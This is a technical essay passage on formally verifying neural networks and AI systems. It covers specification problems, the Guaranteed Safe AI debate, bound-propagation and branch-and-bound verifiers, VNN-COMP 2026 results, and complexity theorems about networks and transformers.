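Distances and speeds at least have units. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, consider a part of a self-driving car that distinguishes humans from other objects, and ask what its specification would be. The obvious attempt is

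$$N(x) = \text{pedestrian} \iff x \text{ shows a pedestrian}, \quad \text{for every image } x.$$

A verifier can use this only if the right-hand side is written as a condition on pixels. Anyone who had such a condition could apply it directly to the camera's images and would have little need for a network.

A programmer who wrote the recogniser by hand, with rules about heads, legs and upright shapes, would have the same problem. She could prove that her program follows the rules, but not that the rules identify pedestrians, who may be sitting on a kerb or wearing a costume. The program that finds the largest number in a list is different, because "it is in the list, and no number in the list exceeds it" completely defines success, regardless of how the program works.

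Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the car and leaving the recogniser unspecified. If $p_{\text{car}}(t)$ and $p_o(t)$ are the positions of the car and of an object $o$ at time $t$, the requirement is

$$\|p_{\text{car}}(t) - p_o(t)\| \ge d \quad \text{for every object } o \text{ and every } t \text{ while the car is moving}.$$

In slides on the subject, Seshia gives the example of automatic braking, where a neural network detects obstacles and the car must keep a minimum distance from them. The distance requirement does not mention pedestrians or machine learning.

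That is a much better specification, but the proof still has to cover how the car detects the object through its camera. A prover needs either a model of how every object looks to the camera in every light, or an assumption such as "the network detects every object within 40 metres", which is again a specification of the recogniser. Seshia and colleagues acknowledge that in city traffic it may be impossible even to list the relevant variables, and that a model which allows too many behaviours produces so many false alarms that verification becomes useless. They suggest working out which assumptions about the surroundings are enough for the proof, and choosing ones the car can monitor as it drives.

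### World model, safety specification, verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose seventeen authors include Seshia and Wing, presents a more ambitious version of this idea. It proposes that developers of dangerous AI systems should have to supply a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes the effects of each output of the AI system. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier guarantees that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. In the notation for controllers, $F$ is the world model and staying out of $U$ is the specification.

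Each part can be more or less rigorous. World models range from learned simulators that nobody can interpret, to models that human experts have audited, to models proved consistent with the laws of physics. The guarantee may be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of failure, or an estimate that approaches such a limit with more computing time. The AI system itself may remain a black box, because the verifier can check its outputs instead.

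Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that specifications are hard to find. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice would need an extremely detailed world model, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it. A rule against advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful would need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a network. "Harm" also has borderline cases that people disagree about. Developers could instead measure something that usually accompanies harm, but a capable system that optimises for this measure may find situations where its advice scores well and still does harm.

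They also give a simple way to account for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, then a policy provably safe in the model for $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, that is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. The value of $\varepsilon$ does not come from the proof, so someone has to estimate it from evidence about the world.

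### Has the difficulty only moved?

Andrew Dickson (*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*) and Hatfield-Dodds (*Formal Verification is Overrated*, 2024) thought the framework moved the hard part of the problem elsewhere. Hatfield-Dodds maintains a widely used software-testing library. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the framework, answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025).

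Dickson argued that any guarantee will concern a simplified representation of the world. He noted that engineers had guarantees about the Perseverance Mars lander's software but not about the landing. Hatfield-Dodds said that the framework had just moved the problem "around a bit", since its advocates still have to convince him that the model matches reality. Ammann replied that a model can be vague without being wrong. "The temperature will stay below 50" may be true even if nobody can predict the temperature. If the model allows for everything that could really happen, and perhaps more, whatever is safe in the model is safe in reality. Engineers call such a model a sound over-approximation. She gave the same answer to Dickson's complaint that a proof would need complete data about the initial state of the world. In a comment on her post, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that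 useful over-approximations are feasible.

Bak and Tran assumed that the intruder aircraft flies straight, but real intruders turn, so a sound model has to include turns. A model that allows every possible turn also allows a faster intruder that is trying to collide. As Bak and Tran observe, the system clearly cannot be safe against that, so the safety property is false and no verifier can prove it. An engineer would have to find a model that covers how real pilots fly but excludes hostile ones, and no proof can confirm that the boundary is in the right place. The critics are therefore right that the difficulty moves, here to the choice of model. Ammann's best answer is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that in this one they are at least written down where other people can object to them.

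She also recommended monitoring the system as it runs and switching to a cautious backup controller if events depart from the model. Hatfield-Dodds liked the idea but thought a real guarantee would make it pointless. That seems a bit unfair, because the guarantee always depended on the model being accurate, which is what the monitor checks.

Dickson thought that advocates were promising to prove a zero failure rate and that any guarantee would hold only for short periods. Ammann pointed out that a proof can also establish an upper limit on the chance of failure, such as at most a 1% chance of overheating. She added that short periods may be enough if the verifier shows at each step that the backup controller could still recover.

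Another common objection is that no formula will capture what people mean by safety. Ammann replied that a formula for one application can be cautious, for example by ruling out certain states of a power grid, without any general theory of human values. She agreed with Dickson, who had doubted that anyone would prove that chatbots never misinform, because natural language is too open-ended. Ammann thought the framework suited well-understood domains such as power grids and supply chains. Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates point to closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but to the dangers of advanced AI in general to argue that it is important. The complaint is fair, although Ammann had argued that securing infrastructure would itself limit the damage a dangerous AI could do.

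The argument about DNA synthesis machines shows how choosing a different property to prove can make the specification much simpler. Hatfield-Dodds understood the proposal to mean that a machine should prove its DNA safe for humans, which he said would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the proposal, answered that a safety board would draw up a list $L$ of permitted sequences, and the machine would only have to be incapable of making anything else. "Every output is in $L$" is about as simple as specifications get. The board would still need biology to decide which sequences to permit.

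Dickson's remaining worry was timing. He argued that AI may soon be good at finding proofs, but that the hardest work is the modelling and specification that come first. Ammann expected AI assistants to draft models for people to audit. Hatfield-Dodds called the agenda vaporware and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this criticism was premature, since the paper was less than a year old and ARIA, a British research agency, was already funding projects.

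Hatfield-Dodds, Ammann and Omohundro hardly disagreed about the weights themselves. Hatfield-Dodds said that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verifiers. Ammann largely agreed, and Omohundro accepted the point for the kind of network behind chatbots. Their framework relies on checking what a network produces, so its success would not refute premise 1 or premise 2.

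### Swapping the network for a program

One way to test whether a difficulty is specific to networks is to replace the network with a symbolic program and see if the difficulty remains. For ACAS Xu, the lookup table is already such a program. Proving that an aircraft using the table never has a near miss would still require a model of the intruder and an invariant for the whole flight. Similarly, a hand-written recogniser still lacks a definition of a pedestrian, and a rule-based adviser still lacks a definition of harm. These are problems of specification, so they are not an argument for or against networks. They do distort the comparison, though, because people tend to use networks for tasks they cannot specify.

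Sincerity is a partial exception. If a program answers questions from a database of statements, an engineer can require that every answer be in the database. That is a usable formula for "says only what it believes", as long as the symbols in the database mean what people think they mean. There is no agreed equivalent for a neural network, so for this property the network's lack of visible organisation makes even the specification harder to write.

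Property 7 of the ACAS Xu networks is the clearest case where the difficulty comes from the weights. It requires that one network never advise a strong turn when the vertical separation is large. This requirement is precise, and an engineer could check it in a lookup table entry by entry, but Katz and colleagues ran out of time trying to verify it for a network of 300 units.

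## Proving a property directly from the weights

Reluplex, the verifier that ran out of time on property 7 in 2017, used no information about what any unit in the ACAS Xu networks was for. Katz and colleagues gave it the weights and a formula, and it searched for an input that violated the formula. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that three newer verifiers settled property 7 and 185 other questions about the same networks, with a limit of 116 seconds for each question. These verifiers also work from the weights alone, and a network with two hidden units is enough to show how.

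### Three bounds for one small network

Let the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ each lie between −1 and 1, and let

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2), \qquad y = h_1+h_2.$$

The claim to prove is that $y \le 3$ for every input in this square.

Interval arithmetic tracks only the smallest and largest value each quantity could have. Both $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ lie between −2 and 2, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ lie between 0 and 2, and $y$ is at most 4. This bound is true but too weak to prove the claim. It allows $h_1$ and $h_2$ to both equal 2 because interval arithmetic doesn't account for the fact that they depend on the same $x_2$. In fact, $h_1$ reaches 2 only when $x_2 = 1$, and $h_2$ only when $x_2 = -1$.

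A straight-line bound does keep that record. Between −2 and 2, the line $z/2+1$ is never below $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, and it touches it at both ends. Using the line for both units gives

$$y \;\le\; \frac{x_1+x_2}{2}+1+\frac{x_1-x_2}{2}+1 \;=\; x_1+2 \;\le\; 3.$$

The $x_2$ terms cancel, which proves the claim. The proof uses a relation between two rows of weights, which a machine finds by adding up coefficients. This contradicts Premise 1, which is that the weights have no organisation a proof could use.

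The third method splits the square according to which units are active. If both are active, $y = 2x_1$. If only $h_1$ is active, $y = x_1+x_2$, and if only $h_2$ is, $y = x_1-x_2$. If neither is active, $y = 0$. None of these exceeds 2 on the square, and the input $(1, 0)$ gives $y = 2$, so the exact maximum is 2.

### Carrying bounds through many layers

Verifiers apply the first two methods to larger networks one layer at a time, which is called bound propagation. For a layer that computes $Wx+b$ from inputs between $l$ and $u$, the interval version is

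$$W^+l + W^-u + b \;\le\; Wx+b \;\le\; W^+u + W^-l + b,$$

where $W^+$ keeps the positive weights and $W^-$ the negative ones. This is cheap, but the slack from each layer feeds into the next. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, measured the damage when they had to use intervals for some of the middle layers. In a network with four layers of 256 units, the final bounds moved by up to about 6 compared with straight-line bounds throughout. With six layers they moved by nearly 800. The bounds were still true, but hardly any useful claim would follow from them.

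A method called CROWN carries straight lines all the way back to the inputs. If a unit's weighted sum $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, CROWN uses

$$\lambda z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}(z-l), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

With $l=-2$ and $u=2$, the right-hand side is the line $z/2+1$ from the example. The slope $\lambda$ of the lower line can be chosen freely. In the small network, the lower line gives $y \ge 2\lambda x_1 \ge -2\lambda$, so $\lambda = 1$ proves only that $y \ge -2$, while $\lambda = 0$ proves that $y \ge 0$, the true minimum. A later version, α-CROWN, improves the final bound by adjusting the slopes of all the units a little at a time, much as training adjusts weights. Every permitted slope gives a true bound, so a poor search weakens the result without making it false.

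Some verifiers use zonotopes instead. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines a zonotope as a centre point plus a set of directions, each multiplied by its own coefficient between −1 and 1. Two quantities can share a coefficient, so zonotopes also capture the cancellation of $x_2$.

All these methods are sound but incomplete. The claim $y \le 2.5$ is true, but the straight lines give an upper bound of only 3, so the verifier has to return "unknown".

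### Branch and bound

A verifier can settle the claim $y \le 2.5$ by combining lines with cases. It starts by splitting on $h_1$. If $h_1$ is inactive, then $y = h_2 \le (x_1-x_2)/2+1 \le 2$, and the verifier need not ask whether $h_2$ is active. If $h_1$ is active, the bound is

$$y \;\le\; (x_1+x_2) + \frac{x_1-x_2}{2}+1 \;\le\; 3,$$

which is not enough, so the verifier splits this case on $h_2$ and gets $2x_1$ and $x_1+x_2$, both at most 2. That makes three cases where listing every pattern would take four.

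This method is called branch and bound. The 300 units of one ACAS Xu network allow up to $2^{300}$ patterns of activity, about $2\times10^{90}$. When a bound is good enough while $k$ units are still undecided, the verifier handles up to $2^k$ patterns at once. Branch and bound is complete, meaning that it settles every question about a ReLU network if given unlimited time. Katz and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-complete, and no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. However, the worst case is a poor guide to how long a particular network takes to verify.

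The difficulty of a proof depends largely on the size of the region the claim covers. If $x_1$ lies between 0.5 and 1 and $x_2$ between −0.4 and 0.4, both units are always active, so $y$ equals $2x_1$ and the verifier doesn't need to split the proof into cases. Units that stay on one side of zero throughout the region, as these do, are called stable. Local robustness is relatively easy to prove partly because many units are stable in a small neighbourhood. For networks with few inputs, a verifier can also create stable units by cutting the input region into smaller pieces. Even a single cut at $x_1=0$ lowers the straight-line bound for the small network from 3 to about 2.67.

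The difficulty also depends on how the weights express a function, not just on which function it is. The VNN-COMP benchmark Relusplitter takes a network and makes stable units unstable without changing any output. This makes a property harder to prove without affecting whether it is true. The two best verifiers in the 2026 competition still answered all 120 of the benchmark's questions, while the verifier in third place overall answered 78%. So premise 1 is partly true, because two networks with identical behaviour can differ greatly in how much their weights help a prover.

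### From Reluplex to α,β-CROWN

Reluplex extended the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities, with rules for ReLU units. It split a unit into two cases only when necessary. On the ACAS Xu networks, its running times ranged from seconds to days. Today's leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, comes from a team led by researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. It won the VNN-COMP competition every year from 2021 to 2026.

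The α stands for the adjustable slopes. The β deals with a weakness in the way bounds and cases fit together. Suppose the verifier wants a lower bound on $y$ in the case where both units are active, so that $y = 2x_1$. Over the whole square that gives only −2. But this case includes only inputs for which $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ are at least zero. Subtracting positive multiples of them can only lower the expression, so for any $\beta_1, \beta_2 \ge 0$

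$$y \;\ge\; 2x_1 - \beta_1(x_1+x_2) - \beta_2(x_1-x_2).$$

With both multipliers equal to 1, the right-hand side is 0, which is the correct minimum. The verifier finds good values of β by adjusting it gradually, as it does for α. Older methods solved a separate linear optimisation problem for each case, whereas α,β-CROWN needs only matrix multiplications, which a graphics processor can do for thousands of cases at once. For some small networks, it also uses a conventional optimisation program.

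### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP gives every verifier the same questions. Each question consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, and each tool runs on one rented machine from a short list of equally priced options. A correct answer earns 10 points, whether the tool proves the property or finds a counterexample. A wrong answer loses 150 points, and "unknown" or running out of time scores zero. This penalty discourages guessing, but a tool still gains points on average by answering whenever its chance of being right is above 15 in 16.

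Thirteen tools entered in 2026. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 questions. α,β-CROWN answered 3,164 correctly, or 94%, proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. Its results on some of the benchmarks follow.

| Benchmark | Weights | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
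| ViT (small image transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet (images) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGGNet16 (images) | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN answered every question about the largest network in the table, but only 62% of those about transformers that are roughly 1,800 times smaller. Five tools answered every question in another benchmark, which includes networks with up to 67 million weights but just two inputs.

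The shares also depend on how people chose the questions. The CIFAR-100 and ViT benchmarks leave out images that a basic version of CROWN could already verify, so the results understate what the tools do on ordinary images. For a less selective measure, one competitor ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier ran out of time on 5% of the 60,000 questions. The worst of the six networks classified 85% of the images correctly, and the verifier proved it both correct and locally robust on 60%. The verifier gave no answer on a further 14%. Their developer had trained all six networks to make such proofs easier, so an ordinary network would probably do worse.

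An entry called SuperSimple gives some idea of how much branch and bound contributes. It searches for a counterexample, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and gives up if these fail. It proved 544 properties, just over a quarter as many as α,β-CROWN. (It also ran without a graphics processor, so branching doesn't account for the entire difference.)

The 2025 and 2026 results provide little like-for-like evidence of progress. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the same point system and choice of machines as in 2026, but only 16 main benchmarks and seven ranked tools. Total scores grow with the number of benchmarks, so the two years' totals can't be compared. All seven tools entered again in 2026. According to the two reports, NeuralSAT used the same version of its code both times and dropped from second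 place to fourth. That fits with other tools having improved, but the questions and the rules for counterexamples also changed.

One of the tools that overtook it was Vibecheck, a newcomer that finished a close second overall. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak (who also helped find the near misses in the ACAS Xu system) created Vibecheck in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code.

### Wrong verdicts

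Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as wrong. These wrong answers include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Vibecheck had none, α,β-CROWN had one, the older tool nnenum had 58, and NeuralSAT had 94. Agate had 955, which its developer attributes largely to a last-minute bug that garbled its counterexamples.

The competition is better at checking refutations than proofs. A tool that reports a violation must supply the input that causes it, and the organisers run the network on that input. If a tool reports that a property holds, it gets its points unless somebody else produces a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for example, samples a network's outputs to look for their extremes. Its developer states that its "holds" verdicts are not sound, but the competition counted 204 of them as correct.

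On the ViT benchmark, a tool called Act reported that the property held for all 200 questions, while the next best tool reported this for 123. But the benchmark's developers had already removed the images for which they could find counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools. A program that always answered "holds" would also have scored 200, so Act's score is not evidence that it proved all 200 properties, though it may have.

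Two benchmarks address this problem. One encodes logic puzzles with known answers as networks, and the other, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples that its developers hid from the usual search methods. α,β-CROWN gave its only wrong answer on SoundnessBench, which the α,β-CROWN team had designed.

A more thorough remedy is for the verifier to write down its proof for a checker to go through. For the claim $y \le 2.5$, the proof would list the three cases and the inequalities used in each. The checker would confirm that the cases cover the whole square, that each line is above the ReLU, and that the sums are correct. The check wouldn't depend on how the verifier chose its splits or slopes, so nobody would have to trust α,β-CROWN's large code base, or code that an AI system wrote for Vibecheck. As with Leroy's checker for register assignments, only the small checking program has to be correct.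 These proofs take storage and checking time, because a proof with a million cases has to record them all. VNN-COMP does not yet require such proofs, though Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal.

### Real numbers and rounded ones

The proofs above treat $x_1$ and $x_2$ as real numbers, but computers round the results of arithmetic. In double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. If the specification requires an output of at most 0.6, the same weights can satisfy it on one machine and violate it on another that adds in a different order.

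Rounding causes two problems. First, the verifier's calculations may be slightly wrong, so that it reports a bound of 3 when the true figure is a little higher. A careful tool prevents this by rounding every upper bound up and every lower bound down. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in 2026, claim this kind of soundness for calculations on an ordinary processor. Checking a written proof with exact fractions also solves this problem. Second, even a perfect proof about real numbers does not cover the rounded calculation that a car or an aircraft performs. To cover it, somebody has to bound the rounding error of the running network and prove the property with at least that much margin.

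The competition's organisers had to account for this when deciding what counts as a counterexample. In earlier years they accepted inputs that met the conditions to within a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another earned points for a "counterexample" that violated only the relaxed version. Under the 2026 rules, the input must lie exactly within the specified region. The organisers then run the network on it with a fixed version of a standard program. If the output breaks the property exactly, the counterexample stands, and any tool that claimed a proof loses 150 points. If the output breaks the property only when they allow an error of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets 10 points, but tools that claimed a proof aren't penalised.

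Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise because their reference program also rounds, so a borderline case could come out differently in other software. They can make the verdict repeatable, but it still depends on the software that runs the network. The seL4 team similarly had to trust a compiler until they extended their proof to machine code.

### The largest networks, and transformers

VGGNet16, with 138 million weights, is the largest network in the 2026 competition. α,β-CROWN proved 18 theorems about it, each covering only one photograph that the developers supplied and a stated set of small changes to that photograph. These sets range from a change to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values.

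The results that cover every state of a system are for much smaller networks. The cersyve benchmark tests for the kind of invariant that the ten ACAS Xu properties lacked, and it uses a network to define the set of states. Three tools answered all 12 questions, proving six and refuting six. These networks have between 1,000 and 4,000 weights and at most six inputs. Each includes a model of the system it controls, so the proofs also depend on that model being right.

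Memory is one practical limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin point out that a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units takes about 4 gigabytes for its weights alone, before the verifier stores any bounds. In their tests, dividing the work between two graphics processors halved the peak memory on each. Dividing only the stored weights saved 34–39% and gave exactly the same bounds as one processor. But they found that the adjustable slopes take up more memory than the weights during branch and bound, so dividing the weights will not be enough.

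Transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, are harder to verify for a different reason. Their attention mechanism multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, and a verifier needs straight-line bounds for those products as well as for other curved functions. The two transformers in the ViT benchmark have only two or three layers and use a simpler replacement for one standard component. They classify about 60% of small images correctly. For 123 images, α,β-CROWN proved that the answer stays the same if each input value changes by at most 1/255 of its range.

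Researchers have begun to apply similar methods to language models. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses CORA, a verifier based on zonotopes, and accepts incomplete results in order to scale. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims to extend findings about a network's inner workings from a single input to a bounded neighbourhood of that input.

The safeNLP benchmark leaves the language model out of the proof. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a classifier with 128 hidden units uses those numbers to decide, for instance, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The developers collected rewordings of a sentence, computed their numbers, and drew the smallest box that contains them all. α,β-CROWN proved that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere inside 418 such boxes. The proofs do not cover the language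 model that produced the numbers, or any rewording whose numbers fall outside the box.

A theorem about everything a user might type to a chatbot would have to cover sequences of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. There are too many to check one by one, even at modest lengths. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about $10^{94}$ sequences of 20 tokens. Bound propagation covers infinitely many inputs at once, but it needs a region described by numbers, such as a small box around the numerical form of one prompt. Nearly all the points in such a box correspond to no text, and a simple paraphrase of the prompt may well lie outside it.

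## What the complexity results show about networks and programs

According to premise 2, a proof about a system without organisation has to cover too many cases to be feasible. The first place to look for a theorem to that effect is complexity theory, which studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size. People usually cite the result that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete.

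A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for solving any of them, and most computer scientists believe none exists (P ≠ NP), though this is unproven. For networks, the problem is to decide whether some input that meets one set of linear conditions produces an output that meets another. If the second set describes bad outputs, the network is safe exactly when the answer is no.

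### A logic puzzle written as a network

Katz and colleagues published the NP-completeness claim with Reluplex in 2017, but their proof had gaps. One component, meant to accept only inputs close to 0 or 1, also accepted everything in between. Sälzer and Lange repaired the proof in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022).

It works by translating a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT puzzle has true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each of which offers three conditions and requires at least one of them to hold. Sälzer and Lange use this example:

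$$(X_0 \text{ or } X_1 \text{ or } X_2) \text{ and } (\text{not } X_0 \text{ or } X_1 \text{ or not } X_2) \text{ and } (\text{not } X_1 \text{ or } X_2 \text{ or } X_3).$$

Deciding whether such a puzzle has a solution is NP-complete. Their simplest construction turns this one into a network with a single hidden layer, whose inputs lie between 0 (false) and 1 (true):

$$\begin{aligned} y = {}& \sum_{i=0}^{3}\left[\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12 - x_i)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i-\tfrac12)\right] \\ & - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x_0-x_1-x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_0-x_1+x_2-1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2-x_3). \end{aligned}$$

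Each bracket is the distance of $x_i$ from ½, which reaches its maximum of ½ only when $x_i$ is 0 or 1. Each of the last three units represents a clause, and outputs 1 if the true-or-false values break the clause and 0 if they satisfy it. So $y$ equals 2 when the input is a solution, such as $(0,1,1,0)$, and is below 2 otherwise. To prove that the output of such a network never reaches the value that marks a solution, an engineer has to prove that the puzzle has no solution. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

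Sälzer and Lange showed that the problem stays NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) even if the weights are limited to zero, one negative number and one positive number. The problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLU units has a fixed limit, because this also limits the number of activity patterns.

NP-completeness does little to support premise 2, because it doesn't show that disorder makes proofs long, and it doesn't distinguish networks from programs. The puzzle network is well organised, since each hidden unit's function can be described in a sentence. The difficulty comes from the puzzle, which was symbolic to begin with. The three clauses could be written as one line of Python that returns True or False, and deciding whether such a line ever returns True is just as hard.

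A result in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) comes closer to premise 2. It concerns language models that might reveal a secret in reply to some prompt of limited length. One leaking prompt is enough to show that a model is unsafe. But if every safe model had a certificate of polynomial size that a program could check in polynomial time, then NP would equal co-NP, the class of problems in which "no" answers are easy to check. Most researchers doubt that, so some safe models probably have no short proof of safety in any format. If NP and co-NP do differ, as is assumed but unproved, this is a theorem like premise 2 about the worst models. However, some logic puzzles without solutions would likewise have no short proof that they are unsolvable, and the theorem doesn't identify disorder as the cause.

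### Rice's theorem

Programs with loops are harder still. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has a given property of what it computes, as long as some programs have that property and others lack it.

This follows from Turing's earlier proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Suppose a verifier could always determine whether a program ever returns 7. To find out whether a program $P$ stops, somebody could write a second program that runs $P$, discards the result and returns 7. The second program returns 7 exactly when $P$ stops, so the verifier would do what Turing proved impossible.

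A layered ReLU network has no loops and performs the same number of operations on every input. Given enough time, branch and bound can answer any question about the network that is written as linear conditions. In this respect, a network of fixed size is easier to verify than an arbitrary program, the opposite of what one would expect from the argument against networks.

That comparison is uneven, because it sets a network that can't loop against a program with loops and unlimited memory. A program without loops is as decidable as the network. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) shows that undecidability returns for recurrent networks, which feed their own results back in as they read a sequence. This result requires unlimited precision, because a recurrent network with a fixed number of bits has only finitely many states. Strictly speaking, Rice's theorem doesn't apply to software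 on a laptop either, since a laptop has finite memory. The theorem separates bounded computations from unbounded ones, and both networks and programs can be of either kind.

### Transformers, length and precision

In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied transformer encoders that read a text and return a verdict, as a spam filter does. They asked whether a program can always determine if there is a text that such an encoder would accept. The answer depends on how long the input may be and how precisely the network calculates.

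- If texts can be of any length, the question is undecidable for encoders with sufficiently detailed information about token positions. This remains true if the number of bits in each calculation grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.
- If texts have a maximum length, the question is decidable, but still at least NP-hard for the same encoders.
- If every number has a fixed number of bits, the question is decidable even for texts of any length, but the worst cases take at least exponential time.

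Two papers sharpened these results. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proved undecidability for transformers with just two attention layers and no information about token order. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studied fixed-precision transformers in which each position attends to a single other position. Under standard assumptions, deciding whether such a transformer accepts any input takes doubly exponential time, on the order of $2^{2^n}$ steps for a transformer of size $n$. It takes this long because these transformers can be extremely compact. Each has an equivalent formula in temporal logic, a symbolic language for statements about sequences, but the formula may have to be exponentially larger and can therefore be too big for a prover to use.

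A chatbot also reads back the text it has written. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformers that write out intermediate steps can carry out any computation a program can, if the number of steps is unlimited. Rice's theorem then applies to them. Deployed chatbots have limits on length and precision, so questions about them are decidable in principle, by an enumeration too long for anyone to finish.

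### One network is not the worst case

These theorems are all about methods that must work for every network or every program of some kind, so they don't rule out a proof about a particular one. The seL4 and CompCert teams wrote in languages to which Rice's theorem applies, but each team needed a theorem about only one program and could rewrite any code that made the proof difficult.

Networks whose weights look meaningless can also have short proofs. Bollig gives two networks of the same shape, with two inputs, three hidden ReLU units and one output. The first has weights of 0, 1 and −1 and computes the larger of its inputs. The second has weights like 0.33, −0.1 and 1.03, and Bollig remarks that it is less clear what it computes. It returns 9.026 for inputs 4 and 9, where the first network returns 9.

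Suppose both inputs of the second network lie between 1 and 10. Its first two hidden units are then always active, and the third is active exactly when $x_1 > x_2$. Multiplying out the weights gives

$$y = \begin{cases} -0.0048\,x_1 + 0.9972\,x_2 + 0.07 & \text{if } x_1 \le x_2,\\ \phantom{-}0.9943\,x_1 - 0.0019\,x_2 + 0.07 & \text{if } x_1 > x_2. \end{cases}$$

In both cases $y$ is within 0.07 of the larger input. This two-case proof establishes a general property from weights that look like noise. Someone still had to guess the specification, though the sample outputs suggest it. The proof also covers only pairs of numbers, whereas the invariant for the loop that finds a maximum covers lists of any length.

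A transformer's design can also determine whether it is hard to verify. Feng and Stiller describe a class of transformers in which the early layers attend only to short windows of neighbouring tokens, and a single attention head then attends to the whole text. For these, certifying that no prompt causes a leak takes polynomial time, provided that the vocabulary is fixed, the final averages are exact and the model's outputs are deterministic. With two layers that attend to the whole text, the problem is as hard as in the general case.

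Some networks are hard to inspect because someone deliberately made them that way. Feng and Stiller mention that, under cryptographic assumptions, a network can hide behaviour that no efficient inspection would find, but people can obfuscate ordinary programs too.

### Every continuous function has an easy network

Interval arithmetic gave an upper bound of 4 for the small network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, whose true maximum on the square is 2. Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2020) that no continuous function makes such slack unavoidable. Let $f$ be a continuous function on a closed, bounded region, and let $\delta$ be any positive tolerance. Then there is a ReLU network that stays within $\delta$ of $f$ and whose interval bounds $l$ and $u$, for every box $B$ of inputs in the region, satisfy

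$$\min_{B} f - \delta \;\le\; l(B) \quad\text{and}\quad u(B) \;\le\; \max_{B} f + \delta.$$

So another network computes almost the same function as the small one, with an interval bound arbitrarily close to 2. The proof method that needs the least computation would be enough for this network.

The theorem is consistent with NP-completeness because it puts no useful limit on the size of the network or the work of finding it. In the puzzle network, the output stays at least 1 below its ceiling if the puzzle has no solution. A single pass through an interval-friendly version with $\delta = \tfrac14$ would therefore show whether the puzzle has a solution. If people could always build that version in polynomial time, they could solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. So unless P = NP, some of these networks are either enormous or very hard to find.

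Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved that a suitable network exists for a known function. Somebody training an image classifier has only examples, and the theorem does not guarantee that adjusting weights to fit them will produce such a network.

### A certificate for every aligned system

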